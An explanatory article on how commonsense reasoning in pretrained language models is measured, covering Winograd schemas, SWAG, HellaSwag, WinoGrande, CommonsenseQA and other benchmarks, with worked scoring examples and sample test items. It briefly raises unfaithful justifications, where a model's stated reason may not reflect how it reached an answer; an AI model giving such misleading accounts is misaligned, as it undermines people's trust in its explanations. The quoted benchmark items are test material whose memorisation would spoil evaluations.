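# Commonsense reasoning deficits in pretrained text generators: the evidence, the benchmarks, and the link to unfaithful justifications

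## Commonsense inference and how a text generator is tested for it

Commonsense reasoning means drawing everyday conclusions from everyday knowledge. People rely on thousands of facts, such as that water runs downhill and that a dropped glass may break, without noticing. Computers have had trouble with this since the early days of artificial intelligence. The problem took a new form in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. The program could fill a page with fluent English, but it sometimes wrote about fires happening under water, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Researchers built dozens of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, to measure failures of this kind. Far stronger models have since replaced GPT-2, but the weakness it displayed has also been suggested as a possible explanation for why language models can give reasons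 for their answers that do not reflect how they reached them.

### Everyday knowledge and the conclusions it supports

Bhargava and Ng (2022), in *Commonsense Knowledge Reasoning and Generation with Pre-trained Language Models*, define commonsense knowledge as information about everyday life that most people accept. *The Odyssey of Commonsense Causality* (2024), a survey of the field, gives "rain leads to slippery roads" as an example and excludes anything that takes special training to learn. Do, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, tried to clarify the category's unclear boundary by contrasting common sense with "referenced knowledge", which people look up, such as whether electrons are smaller than mesons. They found that the best indicator of common sense was whether a person could learn the fact from their own experience. By that standard, roughly a quarter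 of the questions they sampled from CommonsenseQA, a popular benchmark, did not test common sense. The models they tested scored 4 to 7 points lower on the commonsense questions than on the others.

Commonsense inference is drawing a conclusion that most adults would draw from everyday knowledge the text leaves unsaid. A reader of "He slipped in the hallway" supposes that the floor was probably wet, although the sentence does not mention water. *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (Davis and Marcus, 2015) gives the example of a six-foot person holding a two-foot person in his arms. Anyone told that the two are father and son infers that the taller one is the father.

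These conclusions are defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn them even when they were reasonable. This sets them apart from the conclusions of deductive arguments, which extra premises never cancel. *Thinking Like a Skeptic* (Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard example of inferring that X flies because X is a bird, then learning that X is a penguin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes the philosopher John Pollock's distinction between two ways a conclusion can be overturned. The first is by a reason to believe the opposite, such as touching the hallway floor and finding it dry. The second is by a reason to think the usual link between slipping and wetness doesn't hold, such as learning that the man was on roller skates, which is no evidence about the floor itself. Defeasibility is awkward for test writers because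 the "right" answer is only the most reasonable one, and the answer key rests on human agreement.

Common sense is also hard to learn from text because people seldom write it down. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, trace this to the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers should say as much as the listener needs and no more. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" about 725,000 times, while "was late" appeared roughly fifteen times as often as "was on time". A program that treated these counts as real-world frequencies would conclude that murder is more common than breathing. Text does convey obvious facts indirectly (a person who writes "both my legs hurt" presupposes having two), so the bias makes common sense harder to learn, but not impossible.

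Language models recover part of what goes unsaid. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) found that models of the GPT-2 period gave better estimates for frequent but unmentioned events than raw text counts would, but overrated very rare ones. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) found that much larger models overcame certain forms of the bias when asked for the typical colours of objects.

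### Having a fact and applying it

A system can contain a fact and still fail to use it. *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) divides commonsense ability into basic knowledge, such as that water always goes down, and the ability to reason over that knowledge, such as working out that someone who is injured should go to the hospital.

To check whether a model has stored a fact, researchers often turn a database entry into a sentence with a blank, such as "Birds can ___", and see whether the model fills it correctly. As Bhargava and Ng point out, this does not require the model to derive anything new. Applying knowledge is more demanding, and no stock of facts can replace that ability. Davis and Marcus imagine a robot waiter that finds a dead cockroach at the bottom of a wine glass. Hardly any text says not to serve wine in such a glass.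 A competent robot presumably would not have the rule stored either, and would work it out from more general knowledge about insects, drinks and guests.

Recent models still fail some tests of commonsense inference. In the car-wash puzzle from *BrainBench* (2026), a model must choose whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Walking usually makes sense for a short trip, but the car has to be there to be washed. Models averaged 40% on puzzles with this kind of hidden physical constraint. *BrainBench* attributes the failures to models not activating knowledge they have. This explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from how obvious the missing fact is.

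*KLEAR* (2026) offers a more direct test, though of knowledge about Korea rather than common sense. It groups questions that require the same fact but increasingly difficult applications of it. When the testers supplied the fact, seven of the eight models scored between 83% and 100% at the middle level, but accuracy at the hardest level was between 63% and 94%. Adding a statement of how the fact applied raised all eight models' scores by 3 to 15 points. The percentages may not carry over to common sense, but the method can distinguish a model that lacks a fact from one that fails to use it, which a plain benchmark cannot do.

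### Next-word prediction and GPT-2

A pretrained text generator is, at bottom, a device for predicting the next word. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every word that could follow. The probability of a whole text is then the product of the probabilities of its parts, each conditional on what came before:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

A text generator writes by repeatedly picking a likely next token, which may be a whole word or a fragment of one, and adding it to the text. Nothing in this procedure compares the text with the world, so any common sense in the output has to come from regularities in the training text.

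Training on that text is called pretraining. It needs no human labels, because the next word in the text is the correct answer. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples of one particular task. In a zero-shot test, the model attempts the task without fine-tuning on any examples of it. The difference matters when testing common sense, because a fine-tuned model may have learned patterns specific to the test as well as the skill the test is supposed to measure.

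*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced GPT-2, mainly to demonstrate zero-shot use. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and learned from 40 gigabytes of web text, a little over 8 million documents. To get readable pages, the team collected links from Reddit posts that had earned at least three "karma" points from other users, which they treated as a sign that people found a page interesting, educational or just funny. This is a sensible way to filter for quality, but it doesn't favour statements of the obvious.

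The name needs some care. Radford and colleagues trained four models, with stated sizes of 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1,542 million parameters, and kept the name GPT-2 for the largest. Other researchers use it for all four. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, tested only the two smallest. (OpenAI later noted on its code page that its original parameter counts were wrong, so the labels 117M and 345M are best read as names.)

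### Four ways to question a model

Sentence scoring is the testing method closest to what the model does. The tester writes two or more sentences, only one of them sensible, and checks which one the model assigns the highest probability. Many question formats convert to it easily. For example, the Winograd Schema Challenge, a well-known test, asks questions such as who "he" is in a sentence about Paul failing to reach George by phone. To convert this to sentence scoring, the tester writes the sentence once with each name in place of the pronoun and compares the probabilities.

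The tester can also ask the model a direct question and have it choose an answer. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) asked models whether they agreed with each of 4,407 statements and told them to begin with "yes" or "no". The probabilities of those two words show how strongly the model favored one answer, which the answer alone would not show.

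A third approach is to let the model write a continuation and check whether it makes sense. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, 2020), the psychologist Gary Marcus gave GPT-2 an opening about putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, and the model continued with a total of five. This kind of test is closer to how people use these systems, but continuations are harder to grade and vary from one attempt to the next.

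Finally, the tester can ask the model for a justification, which is a reason in ordinary language that the model generates for its own answer. Grading a justification involves two separate judgments. A reader can tell from the text whether the reason supports the answer, but needs evidence about the model to tell whether the reason reflects what actually led the model to that answer.

These methods can disagree. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) compared the probabilities that models assigned to "if" sentences with the ratings the same models gave when asked directly, and found only a weak positive correlation. So what it means to call a sentence plausible to a model can depend on how plausibility was measured.

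### Working out a sentence score

Zhou and colleagues define the score of a sentence S with n words as the average log probability of its words:

Score(S) = (1/n) Σ log P(w_k | context_k)

Here w_k is the k-th word, and context_k is the text the model uses to predict it, which for GPT-2 is the words to the left. Logarithms turn a product of small numbers into a sum. The logarithm of any probability below 1 is negative, so a score closer to zero is better.

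Zhou and colleagues illustrate the idea with a turkey and an elephant going into a fridge. The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic, with natural logarithms:

| Word | Turkey sentence: probability | Log | Elephant sentence: probability | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| put | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| a / an | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0.04 | −3.22 |
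| turkey / elephant | 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.005 | −5.30 |
| into | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| the | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| fridge | 0.04 | −3.22 | 0.002 | −6.21 |
| **Sum** | | **−21.64** | | **−24.64** |
| **Score (sum ÷ 7)** | | **−3.09** | | **−3.52** |

The turkey sentence gets the higher probability. With these numbers, the article and the animal together are equally probable in both sentences, so the whole difference comes from the last word. A model that reads left to right predicts the animal before it reaches the fridge, so the mismatch can only lower the probability of the last word. Models such as BERT, a contemporary of GPT-2, use the words on both sides of a gap, so they can assign a low probability to the elephant itself.

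Dividing by n reduces the effect of sentence length on the score but does not remove it. Suppose the turkey sentence ends with "after dinner", and the two extra words have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.2. Its sum falls to −26.24, below the elephant sentence's, although it is still sensible. Its average is −2.92, which is above the elephant sentence's. That average is also higher than the shorter turkey sentence's, but only because the added ending is easy to predict.

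A deeper limit is that probability in text differs from plausibility in the world. For example, a model may not assign a low probability to an elephant being in a fridge if its training text repeats the old joke about one often enough. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) argues that impossible events still get low scores because they hardly ever occur in training text, whereas merely unlikely events are written about a great deal. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) suggests this is too optimistic, since it found that model predictions do not reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones.

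### Chance level and human baseline

The model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly, and it has to be compared with the chance level and the human baseline to be meaningful. The chance level is the score expected from blind guessing, which is 50% with two options, 33% with three and 25% with four. A score of 45% is thus worse than guessing on a two-option test but well above it on a four-option one. The human baseline is people's score on the same questions, and it shows roughly how much room there is to improve.

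Zhou and colleagues report human accuracy of 92% on their two-option version of the Winograd questions and 88% on SWAG, a four-option test about what happens next. Guessing would score 50% on the first and 25% on the second. A hypothetical model that scored 60% on both would have covered 10 of the 42 points between guessing and human accuracy on the Winograd questions, or about a quarter of the distance, and 35 of the 63 points on SWAG, or more than half.

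The Winograd set has only 273 questions, so random guessing would score between about 44% and 56% on it 95% of the time, and a score of 55% is weak evidence that a model does better than chance. Human scores are also an imprecise standard. If people get 88% on SWAG, they disagree with the answer key on about one question in eight, and some of those disagreements may not be mistakes, because the conclusions are defeasible.

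## Multiple-choice tests of common sense and how they are built

The Winograd Schema Challenge began as a proposed replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a human judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012), in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, objected that the Turing test rewards deception, since a machine has to invent personal details such as its height and parents. Free conversation also makes it easy for the machine to dodge questions. Instead, they proposed short questions about pronouns that an ordinary adult can answer at once and anyone can grade.

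### One word that flips the answer

The first example is about a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase "because it's too big". The question is which of the two is too big, and the answer is the trophy. If only the word "big" is changed to "small", the answer becomes the suitcase. A reader gets both versions right by thinking about why an object might not fit in a container: either the object is too large or the container is too small.

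A pair like this is a Winograd schema. It is named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who published an early example in 1972 in which town councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared (or advocated) violence. The sentence must mention two parties, and the pronoun must grammatically fit either one. Swapping one "special word" for its alternate must change which party the pronoun refers to and still leave a sensible sentence.

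This swap is meant to prevent a program from succeeding through word statistics alone. A program that always picks the first noun, or always picks "trophy" because trophies turn up more often in sentences of this kind, will get one version of each pair right and the other wrong. Its score will be 50%, no better than guessing. To do better, it has to respond correctly to the special word. Levesque and colleagues thought that a large collection of text would be little help with that. In another of their pairs, Joan thanks Susan for the help she had "given" or "received", and the choice of verb changes who "she" is, even though the two verbs appear in much the same contexts.

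The protection disappears if the special word is more closely associated with one of the nouns. In "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", only the women can be pregnant, so a program can ignore the rest of the sentence. The problem is subtler when a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going fast. A bus can go fast too, but racecars are more strongly associated with speed. Levesque and colleagues suggested replacing the racecar with a delivery truck. Other candidate questions fail because they have no obvious answer. If Frank was pleased when Bill said that he was the winner, either man could have won.

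Good schemas are therefore slow to write, which has kept the standard set small. They were also hard for programs in 2016. The best entry in a contest that year scored 58%, according to *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the contest's web page, and nobody won a prize. Within a few years, language models scored above 90% on versions of the test.

### Generating wrong answers and filtering them

Researchers who wanted tens of thousands of questions, enough to train models as well as test them, turned to crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. But people who write many wrong answers fall into habits, which can leave annotation artefacts, accidental patterns that let a model find the right answer without the intended reasoning. *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) cites the Story Cloze Test, which asks for the right ending to a short story. Models did well on it even when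 they saw only the endings.

In *SWAG*, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) tried to remove such patterns automatically. Their method, adversarial filtering, trains a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) to tell real endings from machine-written ones. The test then keeps only the wrong answers that the classifier fails to spot.

The raw material for SWAG was captions from online videos and films. Each question gives one caption and the opening words of the next, and the right answer is the way the next caption actually continued. A woman on stage takes a seat at the piano, for instance, and then "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". One of the wrong options has her sitting on a bench while her sister plays with a doll. To produce the wrong endings, the team went through these steps:

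1. A language model writes 1,023 different endings for each caption. Nine of them become the provisional wrong answers, and the rest wait in a pool.
2. The program splits the questions at random, 80% to 20%, and trains a classifier on the larger part to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In the smaller part, it looks for wrong answers that the classifier scored below the real ending. It swaps up to two of these per question for endings from the pool with higher scores.
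4. It makes a new random split, trains a new classifier and repeats, until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

The random splits ensure that the classifier is only tested on questions it did not train on. In SWAG, it combined four small models that used surface features such as an ending's length, its words and how predictable they were. Zellers and colleagues kept the classifier shallow because they wanted to remove stylistic clues to the right answer while leaving the wrong endings implausible enough for a test-taker to reject. Its accuracy fell over the rounds from about 60% to near chance.

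### One round of filtering, worked through

In this example, one caption describes someone who sits on a fence, talks to the camera and points out horses, and the next caption starts with "Someone". For simplicity, the question has three wrong answers instead of nine. Most of the endings below come from the instructions for SWAG's crowd workers, but the third ending, the last ending and all the scores are invented. Each score is the classifier's estimate of how likely the ending is to be real.

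| Ending | Role before the round | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| is shown riding a horse | real ending | 0.60 | stays |
| rides a horse using a hose | wrong answer | 0.55 | stays |
| talks the camera to the talking | wrong answer | 0.30 | goes back to the pool |
| , the horse in a plaza field | wrong answer | 0.05 | goes back to the pool |
| stands in front of a podium | in the pool | 0.65 | becomes a wrong answer |
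| hands the fence to a horse | in the pool | 0.75 | becomes a wrong answer |

Before the round, the classifier gives the real ending the highest score of the four options, so it gets the question right. It easily rejects all three wrong answers, but the procedure can replace only two, and here it replaces the two with the lowest scores. After the round, two wrong answers score higher than the real ending, and the classifier would pick the ending with the fence. The next classifier trains on the altered questions and may learn to use a new clue, which later replacements then remove.

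None of these steps checks whether an ending makes sense. Standing in front of a podium, for example, is a possible next action, so marking it wrong would be unfair. Crowd workers therefore read the real ending mixed in with five generated endings that had passed the filter, labelled each as likely, unlikely or gibberish, and chose the best two. They labelled a third of the generated endings likely, so the check was needed. They ranked the real ending first or second 73.7% of the time, and the team removed any generated ending that made the top two.

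### Why SWAG fell to BERT

SWAG came out in August 2018, when the best model scored 59.2% and people scored 88%. BERT appeared two months later and soon passed 86%.

In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained and tested BERT on altered versions of the questions. BERT scored 86.7% with intact questions and still scored 74.8% when they deleted the caption, leaving only the four endings. Keeping the caption but scrambling the words of every ending lowered the intact score by less than 10 points. With no caption and scrambled endings, BERT scored 60.4%, which was more than the previous best model had scored on the intact questions. A person would have very little basis for choosing an ending in that condition, so BERT must have detected traces of machine writing that the shallow classifier had missed.

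BERT learned to do this mostly during fine-tuning. It needed 64 training examples to overtake the older model, but about 16,000 to come close to human accuracy. If it had already acquired the relevant common sense in pretraining, it presumably would have needed far fewer.

A better classifier would not have fixed SWAG. When the team reran the filtering with BERT as the classifier, BERT's accuracy leveled off at about 75% because the pool had too few convincing endings to swap in. SWAG's endings came from an older, weaker kind of language model. When the team generated them with GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%. Filtering can only select from the endings available, so the quality of the test depends heavily on the model that writes them.

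HellaSwag, the replacement, used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT to filter them. It also added passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles, with endings two sentences long. That length was a compromise between making the questions hard for BERT and keeping them easy for people. After filtering, BERT's accuracy was 35% on one-sentence WikiHow endings, 40% on two-sentence endings and 50% on three-sentence endings, since a longer text has more places for a machine-written passage to go wrong. People benefit from the extra length too. At first they answered 93.5% of the WikiHow questions correctly but only 60% of the shorter video questions, and several rounds of human checking raised the video figure to 94%.

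In one HellaSwag question, a man takes out a sharpening stone and a knife and explains how to sharpen the knife. He then stops and cuts slivers of paper to show how sharp it is. BERT gave practically all its probability to an ending in which he uses the knife to smooth the stone. Overall, BERT scored 47.3%, against 95.6% for people. A copy of BERT trained on SWAG instead of HellaSwag scored only 34.6%, even though the two tests have the same format and share some video material. Most of what it learned from SWAG was therefore specific to that test.

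### Throwing out easy questions

In a Winograd question the wrong answer is the other noun, so there is no ending to replace. For *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) discarded whole questions instead. They first had crowd workers write 77,000 Winograd-style questions in pairs. Each pair had to include a word from a randomly assigned WikiHow article, which kept the workers from repeating themselves. Other workers checked the questions, and 53,000 passed.

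But checking questions one by one was not enough, because models also pick up patterns that run through a dataset as a whole, as *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) explains. To find these patterns, Sakaguchi and colleagues developed an algorithm called AFLite. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on 6,000 of the questions and then discarded those. They used RoBERTa to turn each of the other 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. AFLite then trained 64 very simple classifiers, each on a random 10,000 embeddings, and had each one predict the answers to the questions it had not been trained on.

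A question's score is the share of these predictions that are correct. If 50 of the 64 classifiers did not train on a question and 45 of those 50 answer it correctly, it scores 0.90, which means the embedding contains a clue to the answer. If only 27 do, it scores 0.54, which is close to guessing. In each round, AFLite deletes the 500 highest-scoring questions among those that score at least 0.75. It stops when fewer than 500 questions score that high, which left 12,282 questions.

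One of the deleted pairs is about a monkey who loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because he found "them" exciting (or dull). A program can solve both versions by matching the pleasant word with the balls he loved and the unpleasant word with the blocks he ignored. Tone doesn't help with a pair that was kept, in which Robert woke up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, so "he" had less (or more) time to get ready for school.

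AFLite's filtering often deleted one question of a pair and kept the other, which removed the protection that the trophy and suitcase pair was designed to give. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the remaining questions have no twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts it at slightly more than half.

RoBERTa scored 79.1% on WinoGrande after training on about 41,000 questions, most of which AFLite had rejected as too easy for the test. After training only on the 9,248 filtered training questions, it did no better than chance. The easy questions clearly helped, but it's harder to tell whether they taught the model common sense or patterns that AFLite had not entirely removed from the test.

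### Questions from a knowledge graph

CommonsenseQA gets its wrong answers from ConceptNet, a knowledge graph that stores everyday knowledge as concepts and the named relations between them. Each of its 32 million entries has three parts, as in "gambler, CapableOf, lose money". Talmor and colleagues removed vague relations and other unsuitable material, which left about 236,000 entries.

CommonsenseQA builds its questions from groups of three answers that have the same relation to one concept in ConceptNet. For example, ConceptNet lists a waterfall, a bridge and a valley as locations connected with a river. A crowd worker then wrote three questions about rivers, each with a different one of these as its only correct answer. One question asks where on a river you could hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day, and the answer is the waterfall. Knowing that waterfalls are associated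 with rivers is not enough to answer it, because bridges and valleys are too. Two more wrong answers, one from ConceptNet and one from the worker, brought the options to five. For the cup question, these two were a pebble and a mountain.

The choice of wrong answers accounts for most of the difficulty. BERT scored 55.9% on the finished test, but 92.3% when random ConceptNet entries replaced the carefully chosen wrong answers. It did especially badly when the right answer had to meet two conditions and a wrong one met only one of them. For example, it selected the Library of Congress over a suitcase as something you can use to store a book while travelling. Its accuracy on such questions was 23.8%, measured on only about two dozen of them.

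CommonsenseQA has no passage to read, so it isolates knowledge of how things relate to each other. Its coverage is lopsided, with 47% of the questions starting from ConceptNet's location relation. This matters less than it might seem, because the workers did not see which relation they were working from and often wrote questions about something else. For example, "What do audiences clap for?" started from the location relation but is about social convention.

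### Objects and people

*PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) tests physical common sense. Each question consists of a goal and two proposed ways to achieve it. In one, the goal is to make an outdoor pillow, and the options are to blow into a trash bag or a tin can and tie it with a rubber band. Choosing correctly depends entirely on knowing that bags are soft and cans are not. In about 60% of the questions, the options differ by only one or two words.

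When Bisk and colleagues asked crowd workers for tasks and tools without any prompting, the workers kept naming forks, knives, hammers and drills rather than less obvious tools such as trash bags. The same reporting bias makes common sense scarce in text. The team got around it by showing each worker a project from Instructables, a website where hobbyists explain how to make things.

The questions in Social IQa are about people's motives, feelings and likely next steps. In one question, Alex has spilled the food she just prepared all over the floor, and the model must choose what she will want to do next. The correct answer is to mop up, and the wrong answers are to taste the food and to run around in the mess. Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) based the questions in *SocialIQA* on events from ATOMIC, a knowledge graph of the causes and effects of 24,000 everyday events.

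Some of the wrong answers in Social IQa are correct answers to a different question about the same story. The team showed workers the story about Alex and asked what she needed to do before the spill, and one replied that she had slippery hands. This answer is wrong in the test only because the test question is about what comes after the spill. Since the worker was trying to answer correctly, it doesn't read like a deliberate mistake.

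BERT's errors suggest that these switched answers worked as intended. It sometimes chose events that would have happened earlier, or the feelings of someone else in the story. Bhargava and Ng note that BERT did better on questions about effects and motives than on questions asking for a description of a person. Some artefacts remained, since BERT picked the right answer 45.5% of the time with both the story and the question deleted, compared with 33% for guessing.

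### Passages and explanations

*Cosmos QA* (Huang, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) adds a passage to read. Crowd workers wrote questions about paragraphs from personal blogs, asking for things the blogger never states. One blogger describes how humbling it is to need someone to dress you every morning and tie your shoes, and the question asks for a possible reason. To answer that the writer has a physical disability, a reader has to combine these details with knowledge of why an adult might need such help. Huang and colleagues estimate that 94% of the questions require common sense of this kind.

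They also tested BERT with parts of the input removed. Its score fell from 67.1% with the full input to 55.9% without the paragraph, but only to 64.5% without the question. They attribute the small drop to the questions being of only a few general types, such as what happened next, so the paragraph and the answers are often enough to guess the question. With only the four answers, BERT still scored 40.3%.

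*Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) presents a test of abductive inference, or reasoning to the most plausible explanation. Each question gives the beginning and end of a short story and asks which of two events in the middle better explains the end. In one example, Carl goes to the store desperately searching for flour tortillas and leaves very frustrated. The two choices are that the cashier was rude and that the store had corn tortillas but no flour ones.

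The problem can be stated in terms of probability. With O₁ for the beginning, O₂ for the end and h for a candidate explanation, Bayes' rule gives:

P(h | O₁, O₂) ∝ P(O₂ | h, O₁) × P(h | O₁)

A good explanation is an event that was reasonably likely to happen after the beginning and would then have made the end likely. Both probabilities depend on the beginning, O₁. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rude cashier and a lack of flour tortillas each had a 2% chance of happening on Carl's trip. A rude cashier frustrates half of all shoppers, while a lack of flour tortillas frustrates only 5% of shoppers in general but 90% of those who came for them. A model that leaves Carl's goal out of the second probability gets 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 for the cashier and 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 for the tortillas, so it picks the cashier. A model that includes his goal gets 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 for the tortillas,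 which is the better explanation.

BERT scored at most 68.9% on this test. It scored 66.6% when given the end of the story without the beginning, so the beginning, which contains the character's goal, added only about two points.

This test also shows how filtering distorts comparisons between models. Before any filtering, BERT scored 88% and GPT 80%. With BERT as the filter, they scored 68.6% and 63.1%. With GPT as the filter, BERT scored 72.0% but GPT fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. Filtering lowered both models' scores, but the model used as the filter lost more. This probably also explains why BERT came last on PIQA, behind the older GPT, since BERT had supplied the embeddings for AFLite.

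### Size and scores at release

All the model scores below are for models from 2019 or earlier. Nearly all of those models had trained on the test's training questions, so their scores are not zero-shot. The last column shows how much of the gap between chance and the human score the best model had closed.

| Test | Questions | Chance | People | Best model at release | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
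| Winograd Schema Challenge (2012) | 273 | 50% | 92.1% | 52.8% (an early system, 2016) | 7% |
| SWAG (2018) | 113,557 | 25% | 88% | 59.2% (ESIM with ELMo) | 54% |
| CommonsenseQA (2018) | 12,247 | 20% | 88.9% | 55.9% (BERT) | 52% |
| Social IQa (2019) | 37,588 | 33% | 84.4% | 64.5% (BERT) | 61% |
| HellaSwag (2019) | 70,000 | 25% | 95.6% | 47.3% (BERT) | 32% |
| WinoGrande (2019) | 43,972, of which 12,282 filtered | 50% | 94.0% | 79.1% (RoBERTa) | 66% |
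| Abductive inference (2019) | about 22,000 stories | 50% | 91.4% | 68.9% (BERT) | 46% |
| Cosmos QA (2019) | 35,588 | 25% | 94.0% | 68.4% (BERT with extra layers) | 63% |
| PIQA (2019) | about 21,000 | 50% | 94.9% | 77.1% (RoBERTa) | 60% |

Most of the human scores are majority votes, in which several people answer each question and the most popular answer counts, so they overstate how well one person does. On SWAG, a single crowd worker scored 82.8%, three voting together scored 85% and five scored 88%. The samples were also often small, with 100 questions for SWAG and CommonsenseQA and 200 for Cosmos QA.

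In 2019 some of the gaps looked likely to last. Zellers and colleagues estimated that, unless the algorithms improved, closing the HellaSwag gap through more pretraining alone would take over 100,000 years on a single graphics processor. For WinoGrande, *WinoWhat* (2025) lists later scores of 83.7% for Google's Gemma 2 27B and 87.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4, which had a few worked examples in its prompt. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so these scores are already old too. A system called UNICORN had already scored higher, at 91.2%, by the time of *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

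## Tests in which the model must write

In every test described so far, the model is given the right answer and only has to rank it above the alternatives. Writing a sensible sentence is a different task. A model that compares a sentence about a turkey in the fridge with one about an elephant in the fridge can pass by giving the turkey sentence a slightly higher probability, even if it would never write either. The pair also suggests that size matters, because only the animal differs. A model that has to write its own sentence gets no such hint, and there are far more bad sentences it could write than good ones.

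Writing is easier in one respect, because the model can keep to subjects it handles well. A model that makes errors about what fits in a fridge may still write sensibly about the weather. Tests of common sense in writing therefore have to restrict what the model writes about, for instance by giving it words it must use or a question it must answer.

Written answers are also harder to grade than multiple-choice answers, which can be checked against a key. A good written answer can take hundreds of forms, and two readers may disagree about whether it is good. Testers can pay people to grade the answers, which is slow and expensive, or use a formula that compares each answer with human-written ones, which is cheap but often misleading.

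### Everyday sentences from a few given words

*CommonGen* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) gave models three to five common nouns and verbs and asked for a sentence that uses all of them to describe an everyday scene. Given "dog, frisbee, catch, throw", a person wrote "The dog catches the frisbee when the boy throws it." Lin and colleagues report that GPT-2 wrote "A dog throws a frisbee at a football player." The sentence is grammatical, but it leaves out "catch", and dogs don't throw frisbees.

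The word sets came from captions of photos and videos, so the words in each set belong together in some real scene. Crowd workers wrote roughly five reference sentences for each of the 1,497 test sets. No two words from a test set appear together in any training set, so a model can't reuse a combination from training. In one case, a model trained on sentences about apples has to write about picking pears from a tree and putting them in a basket.

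Lin and colleagues scored the sentences in several ways. Coverage is the percentage of the given words that appear in the sentence. SPICE, a measure from research on image captions, turns each sentence into a rough diagram of the things in it and how they relate, and compares that with the diagrams for the reference sentences. BLEU, which counts shared words and phrases, comes from machine translation. All the models in this table had trained on CommonGen's training sentences:

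| Writer | Coverage | SPICE | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 79.1 | 23.6 | 23.7 |
| BART (Facebook) | 97.4 | 28.0 | 29.0 |
| T5-Large (Google) | 95.3 | 28.9 | 32.0 |
| People | 99.3 | 52.4 | 46.5 |

The best model reached only 55% of the human SPICE score. People also score far below 100, because each person's sentence is scored against the sentences others wrote for the same words, and different people imagine different scenes.

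To check the measures, five graduate students compared sentences from six of the models. The correlation with the students' ranking of the models was 0.94 for SPICE and 0.78 for BLEU, where 1 would be the identical order. With six models, 0.94 corresponds to one pair of neighbours in the wrong order. This is weak evidence for SPICE, since six models leave little room for the rankings to differ.

### Saying why a statement is nonsense

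Wang, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 4*, describe a competition, ComVE, that tested picking and writing on the same kind of material. It had three subtasks:

| Subtask | Example | Best system | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the nonsensical statement out of two | John puts a turkey, or an elephant, into the fridge | 97.0% | 99.1% |
| Pick the right reason out of three | "An elephant is much bigger than a fridge", not "An elephant cannot eat a fridge" | 95.0% | 97.8% |
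| Write the reason | No options given | 2.10 out of 3 | 2.58 out of 3 |

For the writing subtask, three crowd workers rated each system's reasons for 100 statements. A reason got 0 if it was incomprehensible or irrelevant, 1 if it only negated or rephrased the statement, 2 if it was appropriate but had small faults, and 3 if it was solid.

The systems came close to human performance on the two multiple-choice subtasks but stayed clearly behind on the writing subtask. Part of this contrast comes from flaws in the answer options. In the training data, words such as "not" and "cannot" were about three times as common in the right reasons as in the wrong ones, and a gap of about 40% remained in the development and test data. A system could use this annotation artefact to choose a reason without understanding it, but adding "not" would not help it write a good one.

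Konar, Huang and colleagues (2020) built the entry that people rated highest, described in *ANA at SemEval-2020 Task 4*, by training GPT-2 on ComVE's reasons and several other collections of commonsense statements and explanations.

Without such training, GPT-2 did badly. In *CS-NLP team at SemEval-2020 Task 4*, Saeedi, Panahi and colleagues (2020) used it with its default settings and got a BLEU score of 6.17, with text that changed topic unnaturally. They then submitted the nonsensical statements unaltered as the "reasons", which scored 17.2 and put them among the top four of 17 entries. In the official results, human raters gave an average of 1.22 to an entry with that BLEU score, apparently theirs.

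### How BLEU rewards the wrong answers

BLEU measures how much of a text also occurs in one or more reference texts. Let p₁ be the share of its single words that occur in a reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ the shares of its two-, three- and four-word sequences that do. Then:

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

B is a penalty below 1 if the text is shorter than the references, and 1 otherwise. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

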